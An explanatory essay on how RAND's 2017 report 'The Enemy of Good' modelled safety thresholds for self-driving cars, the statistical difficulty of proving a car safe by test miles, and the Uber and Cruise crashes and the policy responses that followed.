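# How RAND's 2017 report "The Enemy of Good" was received, and its influence on self-driving car policy

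## What the 2017 report claimed and how its model works

In November 2017, the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research institute, published *The Enemy of Good* by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. Kalra and Groves asked how safe a self-driving car should be before the public may use it. They used the term "highly automated vehicle" (HAV) for a vehicle that does all the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions. They compared allowing the cars to be sold once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They found that the earlier release saves more lives in the long run, over half a million more in some scenarios, and concluded that people who hold out for a nearly perfect car are letting the perfect be the enemy of the good.

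### The question in 2017

More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, according to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), RAND's article presenting the research to general readers. Human error caused more than 90 percent of crashes, and a computer is never drunk, distracted or tired. Those three failings account for less than the 90 percent suggests. In her testimony to a House subcommittee that May, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) said that drunk driving was involved in 29 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. She expected further safety gains from better perception and faster braking and steering, but also some new dangers, such as cyberattacks.

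Nobody had settled what safety threshold the cars should meet. The federal Department of Transportation's guidelines were voluntary, which Kalra thought might reflect uncertainty about what standards to apply and how to test them. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017) described bills in Congress that would for the first time give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, new tools to oversee autonomous vehicles. The House passed its version in September 2017, while the Senate was still drafting. California seemed ready to let companies test cars with nobody at the wheel from June 2018.

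RAND's article began with a remark by Mark Rosekind, who had headed NHTSA under President Obama. Rosekind told a symposium in San Francisco in July 2016 that "we also can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect", and asked how many lives might be lost in the meantime. But he went on to say, in the full speech reproduced in NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), that "equivalency is not good enough" and that the cars had to be two times, five times, or perhaps ten times safer than human drivers. A month earlier, as New Equipment Digest reported, he had told a conference in Michigan, "We need to start with two times better." Twice as safe means half as many crashes, which is much stricter than RAND's 10 percent fewer. Ten times as safe means 90 percent fewer, which is RAND's strictest waiting policy. Rosekind therefore favored a threshold somewhere between the two policies that RAND compared.

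Kalra had made the argument before she had a model to support it. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a USA Today commentary that RAND republished in February 2016, she called the insistence on flawless machines "a classic case of the perfect being the enemy of the good". She thought it seemed sensible to allow the cars on the road once they were safer than the average driver. She even considered allowing them slightly earlier, because developers might use early deployment to improve them quickly and so save more lives overall. She also warned that manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as the rule required, and that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

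RAND paid for the 2017 research with donations and its own operating income. It disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had any influence on the report.

### How the model works

Kalra and Groves did their calculations with the RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety, or MAVS. The model is simple, as Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user supplies assumptions about the future, and MAVS computes how many people would die on the roads each year with self-driving cars and without them. The difference is the number of lives saved or lost.

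The model first calculates the baseline, which is the number of deaths each year in a future without self-driving cars. It multiplies the total miles driven by the death rate per mile. The result depends on how fast total miles grow and how the death rate changes as ordinary cars get safer or more dangerous. In 2015, the rate was 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, according to figures in Kalra's testimony.

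For the remaining inputs, the user sets when self-driving cars arrive, how quickly they spread, and how much of the driving they eventually take over. The user also decides whether the cars lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first, and how safe they become. The last input is whether owners can upgrade a car they have already bought, which matters because people keep cars for many years. If half the self-driving miles are driven by old cars that are still only 10 percent safer, and half by new ones that are 90 percent safer, the self-driving fleet is only 50 percent safer.

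As long as total travel stays the same, the core of the arithmetic is one multiplication:

deaths avoided in a year = baseline deaths × share of miles driven by self-driving cars × safety advantage

If 40,000 people would otherwise die on the roads each year, self-driving cars that cover 20 percent of all miles and are 10 percent safer than human drivers prevent 40,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 800 deaths, or 2 percent of the total. If they cover 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer, they prevent 40,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 28,800 deaths, or 72 percent. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes decades later, when the cars are both common and much safer than human drivers, and how much a policy hastens or delays that point matters far more than anything that happens in the first few years.

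The other inputs can also change the result, especially early on. If the convenience of self-driving cars raises total travel by 3 percent, the year's deaths in the first example come to 40,000 × 1.03 × 0.98 = 40,376. That is 376 more than if the cars had never existed, even though each of them is safer than a human driver. In the second example, the same 3 percent adds 336 deaths, which is small next to the 28,800 lives saved. Progress in ordinary cars also shrinks the benefit. If they become 20 percent safer, the baseline falls to 32,000 deaths, and self-driving cars that are 90 percent safer than today's drivers prevent 22,400 deaths at an 80 percent share.

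Nobody knew the right values for these inputs in 2017. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool that lets readers build their own scenarios, describes the forces behind them as "deeply uncertain", meaning there is no sound basis even for giving the odds. Kalra and Groves therefore ran the model through 500 different futures, rather than forecasting one, and checked which policy did best in each. RAND had long used this approach, known as robust decision making, for problems such as water planning under climate change. The analyst looks for a choice that works well across a wide range of futures, rather than the best choice for the most likely one, as in a conventional study. Both authors had a background in this approach. Kalra had directed RAND's Center for Decision Making Under Uncertainty, and Groves co-directed its Water and Climate Resilience Center.

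A policy that wins in all 500 futures does so under every combination of assumptions the researchers tried, but that does not make it 100 percent likely to win.

### The two published scenarios

RAND's article described two of the futures in detail. In the first, consumers can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. Most people are skeptical at first, and it takes 40 years for the cars to account for 80 percent of all miles traveled. Their safety improves much faster, and by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than today's human drivers. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives.

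In the second future, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, and sales don't begin until 2040. Buyers trust these cars more readily, so the cars take 30 years instead of 40 to reach 80 percent of miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

RAND argued that early release gives the cars more time on the road and also makes them better sooner, because their machine-learning software improves with driving experience. In the two scenarios, cars that go on sale in 2020 become 90 percent safer by 2035, while cars confined to test fleets reach that level by 2040 and go on sale then. Learning on the road therefore accounts for only five of the twenty years between the two start dates. The other fifteen come from delaying release, while the first scenario already has cars on the road that drive better than people do.

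A reconstruction much cruder than MAVS roughly estimates the lives at stake in those years. It assumes that there are 40,000 baseline deaths every year, that adoption and safety rise linearly, that every self-driving car on the road has the latest upgrade, and that adoption stays at 80 percent once it reaches that level.

| Assumed course of events | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10 percent safer, rising to 90 percent by 2035 | 840,000 |
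| Release in 2040 at 90 percent safer | 432,000 |
| Release in 2035 at 90 percent safer (test fleets learn as fast as cars on sale) | 576,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10 percent safer, with no later improvement | 96,000 |

The first two results are each about a quarter lower than RAND's, as expected if RAND's baseline deaths grow over time, and the ratio between them is nearly the same as in RAND's results. The third row separates the effect of starting later from the effect of learning more slowly. Even if test fleets learned as fast as cars in public use, waiting would still lead to 264,000 more deaths. That is about two thirds of the gap, and slower learning accounts for the remaining third. Applied to RAND's 520,000, the same split gives roughly 340,000 deaths from the later start and 180,000 from slower learning.

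In the fourth row, cars released in 2020 never improve, and they would save far fewer lives than the waiting policy does. On these assumptions, they would have to average about 45 percent safer over the whole period to save as many. The case for a low threshold therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve after people buy them, because being 10 percent safer saves rather few lives by itself. A company able to build a far better car in 2040 could sell it under either policy, so early release would save fewer lives in this way only if the lenient rule itself slowed improvement. That could happen if manufacturers built only to the minimum, as Kalra worried in 2016 that they might.

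RAND revised the article on December 22, 2017, "to provide more clarity about the range of future scenarios". The original wording survives in a repost, Innovation Toronto's *Waiting for perfection in autonomous vehicles may cost lives*. In the revision, RAND explained that the 500 futures vary the trends for ordinary cars as well as for self-driving ones, and that Americans travel more and more in the 2020 scenario, which would lead to more deaths in a future without self-driving cars. The totals did not change, but the addition helps explain the 1.1 million, which RAND measured against a death toll that climbs for fifty years. The saving would be smaller if deaths stayed at today's 37,000 a year.

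### The findings and the authors' own doubts

Kalra and Groves's short-term result is weaker than their long-term one. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes them as writing that, in the short term, early release saves more lives than waiting "in nearly all conditions". In the long term, it does so "under all combinations of conditions we explored", in many cases by more than half a million lives. At best, waiting saved about as many lives as early release. This required the cars to improve rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought "seem[ed] implausible".

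That last step is a judgment about engineering. MAVS takes the speed of improvement as an input, so the 500 runs are not evidence for that judgment. If the user assumes that the technology improves slowly with only test fleets, the model will show that waiting leads to many more deaths. Kalra and Groves still had good reason for their view in 2017, because developers had only small fleets on public roads, with trained safety drivers (people who sit behind the wheel to take over when the system fails), and were accumulating miles slowly.

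It is also less surprising than it sounds that early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario. If the cars are safer than human drivers from the start, every mile they drive in place of a human saves lives on average, and releasing them earlier means more such miles. Early release could lead to more deaths than waiting only if it had some harmful side effect, such as adding a lot of traffic, slowing the cars' improvement, or putting buyers off for years.

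Kalra worried most about putting buyers off. She told a RAND writer that a major backlash against a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt" and might lead to the greatest loss of life. She said the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect. The report also conceded that a threshold of 10 percent might be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and that a middle ground "may prove to save the most lives overall".

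This does not contradict the finding that early release won in every future, because backlash is not among the inputs that Kalra and Groves list for MAVS. A user could imitate backlash by slowing adoption, but the model cannot make a crash in one year change what voters or buyers do in the next.

In the rough reconstruction, the cars save only about 2,800 lives in the first five years after a 2020 release. If a crash then halted both sales and improvement, and both later resumed where they stopped, the halt would have to last about 14 years before early release did worse than waiting until 2040. A modest delay could easily be worthwhile if it prevented a much longer halt, which is one way to arrive at Kalra's middle ground.

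Kalra and Groves stated their thesis from a "utilitarian standpoint", judging a policy by the total number of deaths, whoever or whatever causes them. The blog post *Rand's AV Study* (2017) quotes the passage at length. They granted that self-driving cars would still kill people under early release, and that society might not accept this even if human drivers would have killed more. Kalra had told Congress in May that disagreement on this point was "not a failure" but an expression of different values. In the same testimony, she suggested a lower bar for demonstration projects in controlled environments and a higher one for general sale. At the time, a company could sell no more than 2,500 vehicles a year under each safety-based exemption from the federal standards, and lawmakers were considering a limit of 100,000. Kalra proposed that regulators start with a smaller number and raise it once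 the cars had demonstrated their safety in use.

All of this assumes that someone can tell when a car has become 10 percent or 90 percent safer than a human driver. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure this before the cars were in wide use.

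## The first press coverage and the problem of proving a car safe enough

Newspapers and websites picked up *The Enemy of Good* at once, and most of them reported its main finding correctly. Said (2017) wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle article *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives, and noted that the cars "currently exist only as test prototypes". For the news service HealthDay, Mozes (2017) compared the 10 percent threshold with the stricter ones in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* and asked two outside experts for their opinion. Groves told Gizmodo Australia that he and Kalra could find no scenario in which waiting for perfection was the smart way to save lives.

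All three stories left out the authors' suggestion that a middle ground might save the most lives. *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Will Cost Lives, Researchers Argue* (Edelstein, 2017), written for the car site The Drive, did mention a middle ground.

Other outlets overlooked that the 10-percent-safer car was an assumption. On public radio in Phoenix, where Waymo was testing its cars, Gerbis's *Waiting For Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives* described a choice between "deploying cars now" that were 10 percent safer and deploying better ones years later. IBTimes UK's *Afraid of self-driving cars crashing* went further and said that the cars "could save 3,000 lives a year right now". In November 2017, nobody had shown that such a car existed. Groves told HealthDay only that the industry and its observers were "quite confident" of building one with current methods.

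The figure of 3,000 doesn't apply when self-driving cars first go on sale, either. Cars that are 10 percent safer prevent 3,000 of 37,000 yearly deaths only if they do about 80 percent of driving, which takes forty years of sales in RAND's first scenario.

CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars Don't Have To Be Perfect To Save Lives* wrongly described RAND's figure for American deaths as "worldwide". The Chronicle put the world's road deaths at more than 1.3 million a year, or about 39 million over thirty years, so half a million lives would be a little over 1 percent of that total. CleanTechnica also asked whether one driver should die so that two others might live. At RAND's threshold the trade is much closer, with nine people dying instead of ten.

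### The first critics

The Chronicle quoted a critic, Harvey Rosenfield, founder of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The quotes came from a report he had written in June, five months before RAND's, so he was not responding to Kalra and Groves. Rosenfield argued that people who expect self-driving cars to eliminate crashes wrongly assume that machines are infallible. He expected "new and unprecedented risks" while self-driving cars shared the road with ordinary ones, and thought it foolhardy to leave life-or-death decisions to algorithms with bugs and biases.

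His first argument doesn't count against RAND's report, because Kalra and Groves assumed that self-driving cars would still kill people. His second is more relevant, because if mixed traffic is as dangerous as Rosenfield feared, a car that its maker judges 10 percent safer than a human driver might actually be more dangerous. RAND's calculation applies only once someone has ruled that out.

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, similarly told HealthDay that the analysis was "deeply speculative", partly because there was no agreed way to measure the safety of self-driving cars or compare them with human drivers. Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the statistical arguments made good sense, but added that people's tolerance for machine error would also matter.

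A month later, the blog post *Rand's AV Study* questioned the assumption that somebody credible could recognize when self-driving cars became as safe as conventional ones, and that other people would listen. The blogger admitted having no expertise in statistics, but the problem was real, and Kalra had already conceded it. When Said asked her how regulators would decide that the cars were safer than people, she said she had "an unsatisfying answer", which was that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate it. She said the companies were struggling with the same problem. Uber's self-driving division had approached RAND that summer for help with a framework for measuring safety.

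### How many miles a proof takes

In April 2016 Kalra and the statistician Susan Paddock had already published a short RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, on whether developers could prove their cars safe by test-driving them. The report starts from the fact that traffic deaths are common in total but very rare per mile. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Paddock pointed out in a statement carried by Fortune (2016) that Google, the most experienced developer, had logged about 1.3 million miles.

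The easiest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. If its true death rate were as high as that of human drivers, a long run without a death would be a lucky accident, and the longer the run, the less likely the luck. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower, the fleet must drive so far that an average human record would produce no deaths only 5 percent of the time:

miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ death rate per mile

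For 95 percent confidence, the numerator is about 3, and dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A car that is only 10 percent safer than human drivers has about a 7 percent chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet that does kill people must drive to show that it does so at a lower rate than human drivers. The distance depends on the test's power, meaning the chance that a fleet which really is safer will pass. At 95 percent confidence, a fleet that is 20 percent safer needs about 5 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of passing and about 11 billion for an 80 percent chance.

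If A is the fleet's true advantage over human drivers (0.2 for 20 percent), their formula for 80 percent power can be rearranged as:

miles needed = (1 − A) ÷ A² × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ human death rate per mile

The 1.645 sets the confidence and the 0.842 sets the power. Because A is squared in the denominator, halving the advantage more than quadruples the distance.

| True advantage over human drivers | Miles needed to show the cars are safer | Time for 100 test cars |
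|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |
| 10 percent | 51 billion | 2,300 years |
| 20 percent | 11 billion | 518 years |
| 75 percent | 0.7 billion | 32 years |
| 90 percent | 0.4 billion | 20 years |

Kalra and Paddock state the results for 5 and 20 percent. The 10 percent row is a new calculation with their formula. The last two rows are also new, but they use exact probabilities because the formula relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when a fleet has only a few deaths.

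The cars that Kalra and Groves wanted to allow on the road are therefore the hardest to tell apart from human drivers. Over 51 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 557 people and a fleet that is 10 percent safer would kill about 501, so the test has to detect a difference of about 56 deaths. Even then, it shows only that the cars are safer by some margin. No amount of driving could prove that a fleet exactly 10 percent safer is at least 10 percent safer.

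Regulators who strictly enforced a 90 percent threshold would have trouble too. A car would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without killing anyone before they could conclude that its death rate is less than a tenth of the human rate. But the worst mistake is to release a car that is more dangerous than the drivers it replaces, and a few hundred million miles are enough to rule that out for a car that meets the threshold.

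Kalra and Paddock thought their figures were optimistic, because they had treated the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At that pace, it drops 10 percent in a little over four years, so a self-driving car that was slightly safer than human drivers could lose that lead before its maker had proved it.

### Releasing cars before anyone can prove them safe

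In February 2017, between the two RAND studies, Kalra told a House subcommittee that the question of how safe a self-driving car is "may be unanswerable prior to widespread use" (Kalra, 2017, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). She did not think this was a reason to prohibit the cars. Once many people used them, the evidence would come quickly, since Americans drive nearly 8 billion miles a day, or 51 billion in about a week.

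Kalra had looked at other ways of testing a car before sale and found none ready. A road test like the one for a driver's license shows basic skill, but it can't show that a car is safe in all the conditions it will meet. The industry's standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, assumes a human driver who can correct the machine's errors. Federal safety standards do not address automated driving systems (Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar, 2020). Kalra saw more merit in Tesla's "shadow mode", in which the software makes decisions while a person drives, and engineers compare its decisions with the driver's. A large fleet can collect a lot of experience this way in weeks without undue risk to the public, but nobody had validated the method. In November she told Gizmodo that simulators could not yet prove safety either.

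Developers also counted disengagements, the occasions when the software fails or a test driver takes over. Google's cars went from one every 600 miles in late 2014 to one every 2,800 miles a year later. Kalra warned that disengagements were a poor measure of safety, because it was unclear what standard of risk the drivers applied. According to the hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Toyota's Gill Pratt thought companies were tempted to test on easy roads because California made the figures public. The witness from General Motors disagreed, and said his company published its data even though it was testing in a very difficult environment.

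Kalra proposed expanding the use of the cars in stages. She compared this to drug approval, in which each phase exposes more people and requires stronger evidence. Companies would begin with pilot studies on simple, well-maintained routes in good weather, at low speeds and with every passenger wearing a seat belt, and would expand them as the cars proved safe. They would also share driving data, so that each company could learn from the others' failures, and report their miles, crashes and failures to policymakers.

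A rough calculation shows why admitting cars in stages helps. Suppose regulators mistakenly admit cars that are 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, and these cars cover 1 percent of the miles driven in America. If 40,000 people would otherwise die on the roads each year, about 40 more would die. The cars would also drive 30 billion miles a year, so regulators could probably detect the mistake from death statistics in about two years.

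But 1 percent of American driving is far more than any pilot study covers. A pilot study can show that a car is much worse than a human driver, but not whether it is 10 percent better or 10 percent worse. At some point, regulators have to allow mass use without statistical proof. Kalra's wording in November 2017 was consistent with this. Canadian Underwriter quoted her as saying the cars should be allowed once they are "judged to be just moderately safer" than a human driver, and a judgment is a lower standard than proof.

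Other people bear the risk if that judgment is wrong, including pedestrians near test cars, who have usually not agreed to it. Kalra told Congress that early adopters and other road users would face dangers that would benefit later adopters, and compared the cars to teenagers, who have to drive badly for a while to learn. Lorenzo Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, set the two RAND positions side by side and called the ethics of transferring risk between current and future users an open question.

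### Replies to the mileage argument

Because deaths are so rare, developers could count crashes or injuries instead, and Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles that would take. Drivers in the United States have about 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At those rates, developers could show that a fleet is 20 percent safer after 65 million miles by counting crashes, or 161 million by counting injuries. For a 10 percent advantage, their formula gives about 290 million and 720 million miles, which a large company could drive.

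The human benchmark is less reliable for more minor crashes because people leave many of them unreported. One estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite would raise the human rate from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A benchmark that may be wrong by a factor of two cannot support a claim of a 10 percent difference. Google's fleet had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, or about 850 per 100 million. Seven were too minor for a report to California's motor vehicle department, and without them the rate drops to about 310.

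Fewer crashes need not mean fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite Blanco and colleagues at Virginia Tech, who found that Google's cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but who could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. Data on deaths remained scarce for years. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles before we can trust* (2025) judged even Waymo's 96 million miles with passengers far too few. Human drivers would cause only about one death over that distance.

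Strigini's own reply is that engineers have reasons to trust a car before it drives its first public mile, including its design, safety analysis and tests. He and his colleagues at City, University of London, redid the calculation with that evidence included. They used Bayesian inference, which begins with a probability based on earlier evidence and updates it as the car drives more miles.

An invented example shows how much prior evidence can help. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a car is 90 percent safer than human drivers, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is only as safe. About 76 million miles without a death would reduce that doubt to 5 percent. If they had started from even odds, they would have needed 300 million, so the prior evidence saves three quarters of the driving. The proportion saved is about the same if the car is either 10 percent safer than people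 or only as safe, but the requirement then falls from roughly 52 billion miles to 13 billion, which is still far too many to drive before release.

Strigini does not claim that the method solves the problem. He thinks Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is miles without accidents, and that confidence in a car's safety after a period of safe driving still "depends heavily" on confidence beforehand. He and Bev Littlewood reached much the same result for airliners in 1993, when they found that test flights before certification added almost no support for claims of extreme reliability. Peter Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, was disappointed that the RAND paper did not mention this earlier work, but he did not think the paper's questions or answers were dated.

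Derek Jones, another member of the list, called the assumed fleet of 100 cars "silly". He proposed 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year. That fleet would take 14 years instead of 400 to drive 8.8 billion miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock give for estimating a death rate to within 20 percent. Strigini answered that a company with 100,000 cars on the road already has permission for mass use, while Kalra and Paddock were asking how to decide whether to give it. Even Jones's fleet would need about 82 years to drive 51 billion miles.

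The discussion began after the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cited the 2016 paper in December 2025 as a reason to look for measures other than side-by-side comparisons. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman (2025), an engineer whose earlier work Kalra had cited to Congress, called the paper dated and listed what people had since learned about the limits of such calculations. Most of his points are further reasons why it is hard to prove a car safe enough. Human crash rates vary so much with conditions that it is difficult to set a benchmark, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one, for example by comparing their cars on low-risk roads with an average that includes dangerous ones. Changes in where the cars drive may also make old evidence irrelevant.

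Every software update may also need its own safety record, which is awkward for *The Enemy of Good*, because its case depends on cars that keep improving through new software. If each new version needs its own record, the 51 billion miles may be the record of a version no longer in use. An update that makes the car safer does little harm to the argument, since the old record then understates the car's safety. But the company would need other evidence that the update had not made the car less safe.

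Koopman's last point, which he develops in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles*, is that a lower total number of deaths is not enough to make a car acceptable. A car can save lives overall and still move risk from one group of people to another, or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. Kalra had given Congress the example of airbags, which shifted risk in this way. In 1977 NHTSA expected them to save about 9,000 lives a year, but decades later they were saving 2,000 to 3,000. Early airbags inflated with enough force to protect an unbelted man, which endangered children, old people and small women. Kalra told the subcommittee that one could have killed someone like her. NHTSA attributed 291 deaths to airbags between 1990 and 2008. Airbags saved far more people than that, but they provoked a backlash because many Americans thought they protected healthy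 adults at the expense of children and the elderly.

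## Fatal crashes and the safety standards that governments chose

In November 2017, Groves expected a "horrific crash" soon after self-driving cars came into use. He told Said that if the public wasn't ready for deaths, "maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years." RAND compared starting sales in 2020 with starting them in 2040, also a 20-year gap. In the rough reconstruction of RAND's model, a crash in 2025 that stopped sales and improvement for 20 years would cut the lives saved by early release from 840,000 to 300,000. Waiting until 2040 would save 432,000, more than the interrupted early release, mostly because RAND assumed that buyers would adopt nearly perfect cars faster.

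The crash came within five months, before anybody could buy a self-driving car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

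The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 350 feet ahead. At that speed, the car needed roughly 140 feet to stop with the hardest braking its software allowed. But the software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and labeled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her past movement to predict her path. It treated her as either standing still or traveling along the next lane, and did not brake for her.

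The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the design called for an audible alert and a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

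Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for these limits. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted that she had glanced at the phone 23 times in the last three minutes and had completed the same route 73 times before. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about this complacency.

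Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones, and fired nine of them. In the fall of 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

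The Uber crash doesn't test RAND's threshold of 10 percent safer than human drivers, because nobody had judged Uber's car safer than a human driver. The NTSB described the system as developmental, with "expectations of failure". The crash also suggests that Uber's cars were not safer than human drivers, since they had driven only a few million miles by then, and a fleet as safe as human drivers has about a 3 percent chance of killing someone in 3 million miles.

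Herzberg died when no self-driving car was on sale, so a strict threshold for sale would not have saved her. Under the waiting policy, safety drivers in test fleets remain the main protection for everyone else on the road for another twenty years. Waiting also does not remove the risk of a backlash.

### Pressing on or slowing down

Ten weeks after the crash, *The bleeding edge* (Cotton, 2018), an article in the technology magazine iStart, used RAND's figures to argue for continuing with self-driving cars. Cotton asked why people have so little tolerance "when machines make human-like mistakes". But Uber's software had failed in a way that a person would not. Someone who saw Herzberg from 350 feet away might misjudge her speed, but would not forget which way she was walking. Cotton did include two points that most of the first coverage had left out: Kalra's warning about a backlash, which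 he called almost prophetic, and her preference for a middle ground. *Self-Driving Cars*, a policy essay in Issues in Science and Technology, also presented RAND's finding as part of the case for introducing the cars quickly.

Around the start of 2019, Brad Templeton's *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* made the argument more strongly than RAND had. Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's self-driving project, did not cite *The Enemy of Good*, but he mentioned RAND's study on test miles, which he thought was wrong. He estimated that each year of delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more American deaths. If a test fleet were 80 times as dangerous as human drivers, it would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles. A mature fleet might drive a trillion miles a year and kill 2,000 people where human drivers would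 have killed 12,500. If the reckless testing brought that mature fleet a year sooner, it would prevent 10,500 deaths and cause 100.

Templeton did not recommend this. He thought people rightly object more to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent, and that a backlash could delay development by more time than recklessness saves. His advice was "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", and by that standard Waymo had probably been too cautious and Uber too careless. The calculation also holds only if taking risks speeds up development. Uber's smaller crews saved money and put more cars on the road, but after the crash the company did no testing on public roads for nine months.

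The product-testing organization Consumer Reports drew the opposite lesson. Its petition, *Tell Uber and Waymo*, blamed the death partly on companies "rushing to get self-driving cars into the marketplace", and demanded that they publish data proving their cars safe before putting them on the road. The petition does not mention RAND, but it uses Kalra's comparison of the cars to teenage drivers to argue against her position, saying in effect that new drivers first have to train under supervision and pass a test. The demand for proof also faces the mileage problem that Kalra and Paddock had described.

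### How large the backlash was

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia also paused their tests, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. Waymo, however, announced plans to order 20,000 Jaguars for a robotaxi service, and its chief executive said its technology would have avoided the crash. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. That same month, Waymo began charging passengers for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, a few miles from where Herzberg died. Uber sold its self-driving division to a rival developer, Aurora, in December 2020.

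Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was closer to the case Kalra and Groves had in mind. It ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco and said they crashed far less often than human drivers. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

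Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco throughout.

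Groves was therefore right about the crash but, so far, wrong about the 20 years. Each crash led to the end of one company's program, while the rest of the industry lost months at most. In the rough reconstruction, even a nine-month halt of the whole industry would lead to about 22,000 additional deaths by 2070, compared with 540,000 for a 20-year halt. But Kalra had worried about a crash caused by a "relatively safe" car, and neither case settles how the public would respond to one, because critics could point to Uber's unwatched cameras and Cruise's dealings with the regulator. A death caused by a careful company with a good record would test the public's patience more.

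### Congress and RAND after 2017

RAND's report cannot have shaped the self-driving bill that the House passed in September 2017, because the report came out two months later. A Senate committee approved the Senate's version, the AV START Act, in October, also before the report came out. Kalra's testimony that year might have had some effect, but it was separate from the report.

Even before the Tempe crash, the Senate bill faced opposition from several Democratic senators who thought its safety provisions were too weak. Two days before Herzberg's death, Uber and Waymo sent the Senate a joint letter urging it to act. Consumer Reports then cited the crash in arguing against the bill, which would have allowed companies to sell large numbers of cars that did not meet every federal safety rule. The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

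The NTSB did not take up RAND's question either. It listed no RAND study among its references and recommended no safety threshold. It asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and to check whether their plans included enough safeguards, such as monitoring of the safety driver. Landsberg wrote that NHTSA should "put safety first and technology advancement second". In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but they could still decide for themselves when a car was safe enough.

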